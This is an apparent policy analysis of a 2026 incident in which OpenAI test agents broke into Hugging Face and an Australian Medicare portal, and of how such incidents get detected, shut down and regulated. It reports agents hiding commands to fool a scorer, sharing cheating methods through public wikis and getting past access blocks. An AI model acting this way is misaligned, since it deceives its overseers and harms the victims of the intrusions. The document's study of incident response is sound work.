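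If METR is right, this was luck, though it is hard to say how much it helped. METR describes the attack as winding down afterwards, but according to OpenAI's own timeline, the remaining agents joined Hugging Face's private network late on 12 July and downloaded its source code at 00:50 on 13 July, more than 23 hours after the others had stopped. The intrusion ended only when Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials later that day. Hugging Face also asked Modal, a cloud company, to shut the agents out of a customer's machine they were using as a base. One agent mistook the lockout for an overloaded server and decided to wait for it to recover.

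The mass exit therefore left Hugging Face with fewer intruders, perhaps far fewer, but did not expel the rest. With several hundred more agents looking for another way in, the lockout might have failed or taken longer, though nobody can test that now.

The timing was unlucky for Hugging Face, because the agents did most of their damage over a weekend. They went from running a first command on one machine to controlling several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

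### How OpenAI learned that it was the source

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and published its account on 16 July. It could tell that the attacker was a system of AI agents but not which model the agents ran on. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI noticed the intrusion only well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI had been alerted.

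On 17 July OpenAI did contact Hugging Face, but as a customer that wanted to know whether the intruder had taken any of its data. (Software developer Simon Willison puts this a day earlier. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, worked from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference in August.)

Two days later an OpenAI security tool raised an alarm about agents in a separate test, running on a different unreleased model. They were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, using access that the earlier agents had left behind. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. They recovered files that included credentials for Hugging Face, so on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled two that its intruder had used, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in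 its own records.

OpenAI discovered its part in the attack because other agents attacked OpenAI itself. This was luck, although OpenAI had set up the alarm that caught them. The luck probably brought the discovery forward by days at most, because Hugging Face had the server name and outside investigators, and would sooner or later have asked OpenAI about the server. The week's delay still mattered, because if OpenAI had known on 13 July, it would have had a strong reason to search for what the agents had left behind, and might have removed it before the agents of 19 July picked it up.

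OpenAI has since introduced a program that monitors the models' written reasoning. The company says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so this is the company's own assessment. An earlier alert would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the test, and on 27 June the staff on call did not stop it.

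### Why the victim used an open-weight model

Hugging Face had to work out from a log of more than 17,000 events what the agents had touched and which of their actions were decoys. It used its own AI agents for this. It first tried leading commercial models, but reading the log meant sending them many real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face writes that the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

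Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that had directed the copying in Anthropic's worm test, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would normally have expected. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the technical account Hugging Face published on 27 July, also relied on GLM-5.2.

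Hugging Face had not foreseen the problem and had to improvise. This went well because the victim happened to be a company with many AI engineers and suitable hardware. A hospital would probably have had neither. Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before they need it. It says it is not arguing against safety filters. Filters are useful here because an attacker could paste in the same commands and ask for improvements. A developer could meet both concerns by vetting response teams in advance and giving them a less restricted model, but a team that had not applied before an attack would still lack access when it needed the model.

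Nobody can withdraw GLM-5.2 from people who have downloaded it. Hugging Face could therefore depend on it, but it would also be hard to stop an attacker from using it.

### What outsiders found later

In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a quantitative trader turned researcher, searched the open web for signs of AI agents acting without permission. According to The Next Web, nobody had tipped them off. They found more than 15,000 edits by OpenAI's agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, which the agents had used since May to share ways of cheating on tasks. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) names Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen as their co-authors and mentions hints that the agents had used many other wikis.

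Reuters reported, according to The Next Web, that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki activity weeks earlier and had not disclosed it while they were dealing with the Hugging Face breach. According to Fortune (2026), the discovery renewed scrutiny of how candid AI companies are about their models' failures.

The first discovery led to a second. On 11 September three people at a startup called Parse learned that agents from the same group had tried to use their product in June. While investigating, they found fragments of code behind a series of shortened web links, and some of the code referred to Hugging Face's internal network. With Byrd, Kitts and others they collected millions of links and reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of code and data from the July attack. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, gives the results.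 Hugging Face knew that the agents had used link shorteners but had not known of this set of links, which had been open to anybody for more than two months. The links contained some of Hugging Face's access keys, but the company had cancelled those in July, so the oversight did little harm.

Chance played a large part in both discoveries, especially the second. The founders of Parse started looking only because the agents had happened to try their product. Once the wiki report was public, though, many people knew what kind of evidence to search for. Similarly, researchers quickly found the domains in later versions of WannaCry after Hutchins had registered the first. Both discoveries filled gaps in what the public and the victims knew, but they came months late and didn't stop an attack in progress.

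The Australian government had the longest known wait to be told of an incident, at least ten weeks. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past repeated blocks and into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, records that the agent opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, but that no personal Medicare information is known to have been exposed. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

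On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, issued a public notice on the risks of AI agents. The notice cited the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agent had been inside an Australian government system five weeks earlier, but nobody had yet told the government.

### Switching off one model, or millions of copies

The agents at Hugging Face depended on models that ran on OpenAI's servers, so when OpenAI stopped its tests, those agents stopped everywhere. No earlier outbreak could be shut off so completely. Even WannaCry's kill-switch domain worked only on machines that could reach it.

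OpenAI took ten days to shut down the prototype and its related models. It began stopping the tests on 19 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down everything that used the prototype's family of models. It stopped all training and use of the prototype on 25 July, then found and shut down one more version from the same family on 29 July. A company can't turn off all its models until it knows where they are running. OpenAI is now building tools that would let responders halt every test of a given type at once.

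A government can also force a company to take a hosted model offline. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The department could do this because it had to give the order to only one company.

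If people have freely copied an open-weight model, there is no such company, and a government would have to deal with the owners of the machines or the firms that host them. The table shows who would have to do what in each situation.

| Function | Model on its developer's servers | Freely copied model |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The developer, the victim or an outsider | Victims and outsiders |
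| Analysing | The developer has the model's reasoning, and the victim has its own logs | Victims have their logs, and anyone can study the model |
| Shutting off | The developer, in minutes to days | The owner of each machine, or its host or internet provider |
| Warning victims | The developer, if it knows who they are | Response teams and nonprofits such as Shadowserver |
| Cleaning up | Each victim | Each owner |
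| Paying | Each victim, unless a court decides otherwise | Each owner |

Noticing is the function most likely to fail for a hosted model, because the developer can't shut the model down until it knows there is a problem. OpenAI now aims to notify its staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect something worrying. If the staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. An hour would have been fast enough for the agents that took most of 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems. The change of default matters more than the speed, because the June test continued when nobody saw a need to stop it, and under the new rule it would stop unless somebody could show that it was safe.

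Hugging Face and OpenAI each had only part of the evidence needed to analyze the incident. Hugging Face could see what the intruder did, but not why or whose it was. OpenAI had the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, which METR used to establish that the agents were looking for information about the scoring. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) had proposed that developers keep such records, as well as logs of the tools each agent used, and give them to investigators on request. A copied model's reasoning would be stored on whichever captured machine produced it, if it was saved at all.

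Even with the model stopped, Hugging Face had to rebuild the machines the agents had taken over, cancel credentials across its systems and hire forensic specialists. OpenAI did the same for its own network with help from the security firm CrowdStrike. METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its analysis.

Neither company described a fund or insurance scheme in its account of the July response. The Los Angeles Times (2026) reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, arguing that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. A judgment against the company might encourage developers to spend more on prevention, but lawsuits take a long time to provide money for a cleanup.

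### What is binding, what is voluntary and what is missing

Companies have a legal duty to report some AI incidents in California and in the European Union.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

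The break-in at Hugging Face, the best-documented case of loss of control, injured nobody. The agents did try to deceive, and METR found that an agent had disguised the commands it was running in about 7 percent of the records METR evaluated. But the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer during a test of their hacking ability, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether that meets the definition in a law written for loss of control.

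The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An accompanying voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed, sets a deadline of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission's power to fine these developers began on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the intrusion. The Act is aimed at models on the European market, but the model that did most of the damage was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The duty to report is more likely to have applied because GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, but this is open to argument.

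Both deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so they do not speed up detection. Both duties also require the company to report to a public authority rather than to the victim, so a report to an office in Sacramento or Brussels would not by itself have told Australia that an agent had been in its Medicare portal.

The other arrangements are voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and since 2025 its members have had an agreement to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. This could help one developer learn from another's mistake. But the members are large AI developers, so the agreement leaves out hospitals, wikis and most other organisations an agent might break into.

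The US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice, because officials have other ways to pressure companies that refuse. Even a strict version would not have covered the July prototype, because it had no release date.

Project Glasswing is a form of preparation. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, and let organisations it selected use the model to find and fix flaws in their software before others had similar tools. A critic in SBS's *'Literally terrifying'*, apparently speaking of this programme, complained that no banks in Europe or Australia received access. The complaint is fair, but if a company gave such a model to every bank, some criminals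 would soon get it too. Glasswing reduces the number of flaws but does not provide anyone to call once an attack has begun.

The US government's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, proposed an information-sharing body for AI. The Department of Homeland Security would lead this AI-ISAC, which would pass warnings about AI-related threats between critical industries. The plan also called for standard incident plans to take AI into account. It created no legal duties and provided no money, and two months later the federal government stopped funding the existing information-sharing centre for states and towns. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face mentions an AI-ISAC in its account of the events of July 2026. A request to cancel some passwords connected their two investigations.

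### Whether to plan for an AI emergency

Wasil, Smith and colleagues argued for formal plans in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), two years before these incidents. They pointed out that governments already prepare for terrorism and pandemics without knowing what form the next attack or outbreak will take. They proposed similar preparation for an AI system that escapes control, the theft of a powerful model and AI-assisted biological weapons. On this view, officials should decide in advance who watches for such events, who must be told about them and what each agency can do.

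The July intrusion supports part of this case. OpenAI had an AI safety incident plan, but it is only now adding a procedure for misbehaving models that defines severity levels and names who can order a shutdown. Decisions about severity and shutdown went wrong in June, and OpenAI could have settled them beforehand with very little effort.

Whether a developer can be left to settle them alone depends on who suffers from a mistake. Suppose that an alarm is genuine with probability *p*, that ignoring a genuine one causes harm *H*, and that pausing the work costs *C*. Pausing is worthwhile if

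pH > C

In an invented example, a pause costs a company $50,000 in lost research time and a break-in costs $10 million in total. The company should pause whenever the chance that the alarm is genuine exceeds 0.5 percent. But if 90 percent of the harm falls on other people and the company counts only its own share, it will wait until the chance exceeds 5 percent. Lawsuits and bad publicity narrow this gap, and a rule set by an outsider would too.

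The case for relying on private response is that the companies involved were able to act. Hugging Face detected the intruder, expelled it and analysed it. OpenAI could shut the agents down and had access to their reasoning. No government agency could have done either job faster, and the agents would have had longer inside Hugging Face's systems if the company had waited for official instructions on 13 July. Many of the Conficker volunteers made a similar argument when they opposed a permanent organisation, on the grounds that each emergency needs different people.

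Another argument on this side is that if investigations became compulsory and led to fines, companies might keep fewer records and let lawyers answer the questions. OpenAI invited METR in, showed it more than a thousand unredacted records and twice asked the investigators back to see more. METR writes that it knew it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced how it drafted and edited its report, though it stands by its conclusions.

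That worry is reasonable, but it also shows the weakness of the voluntary system. OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry and could remove non-public information from the published text. METR reports no important removals beyond those it marks. Still, an investigator that has to consider whether the company will invite it back is less independent than an air accident inspector. METR wants independent researchers to examine the root causes of serious incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR estimates that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, with a narrower one first to give the public the basic facts. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes a duty to preserve records, which would remove the easiest way for a company to obstruct such an inquiry.

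The two positions differ more on what should happen after the first hours of an incident than on the first hours themselves. Almost nobody proposes that officials run a company's servers during an incident. A government could leave the shutdown to the developer and still require it to warn known victims within a day or two. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to send a few emails, and Australia would have learned about its portal in the summer.

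Neither a duty on the developer nor private response offers much yet against a freely copied model. The duty would achieve little once the copies are on other people's machines. Private response would depend on thousands of owners acting separately, many of whom would not know they had anything to clean. A plan would need internet providers that have agreed in advance to disconnect infected customers, and response teams that have already tested a model of their own.
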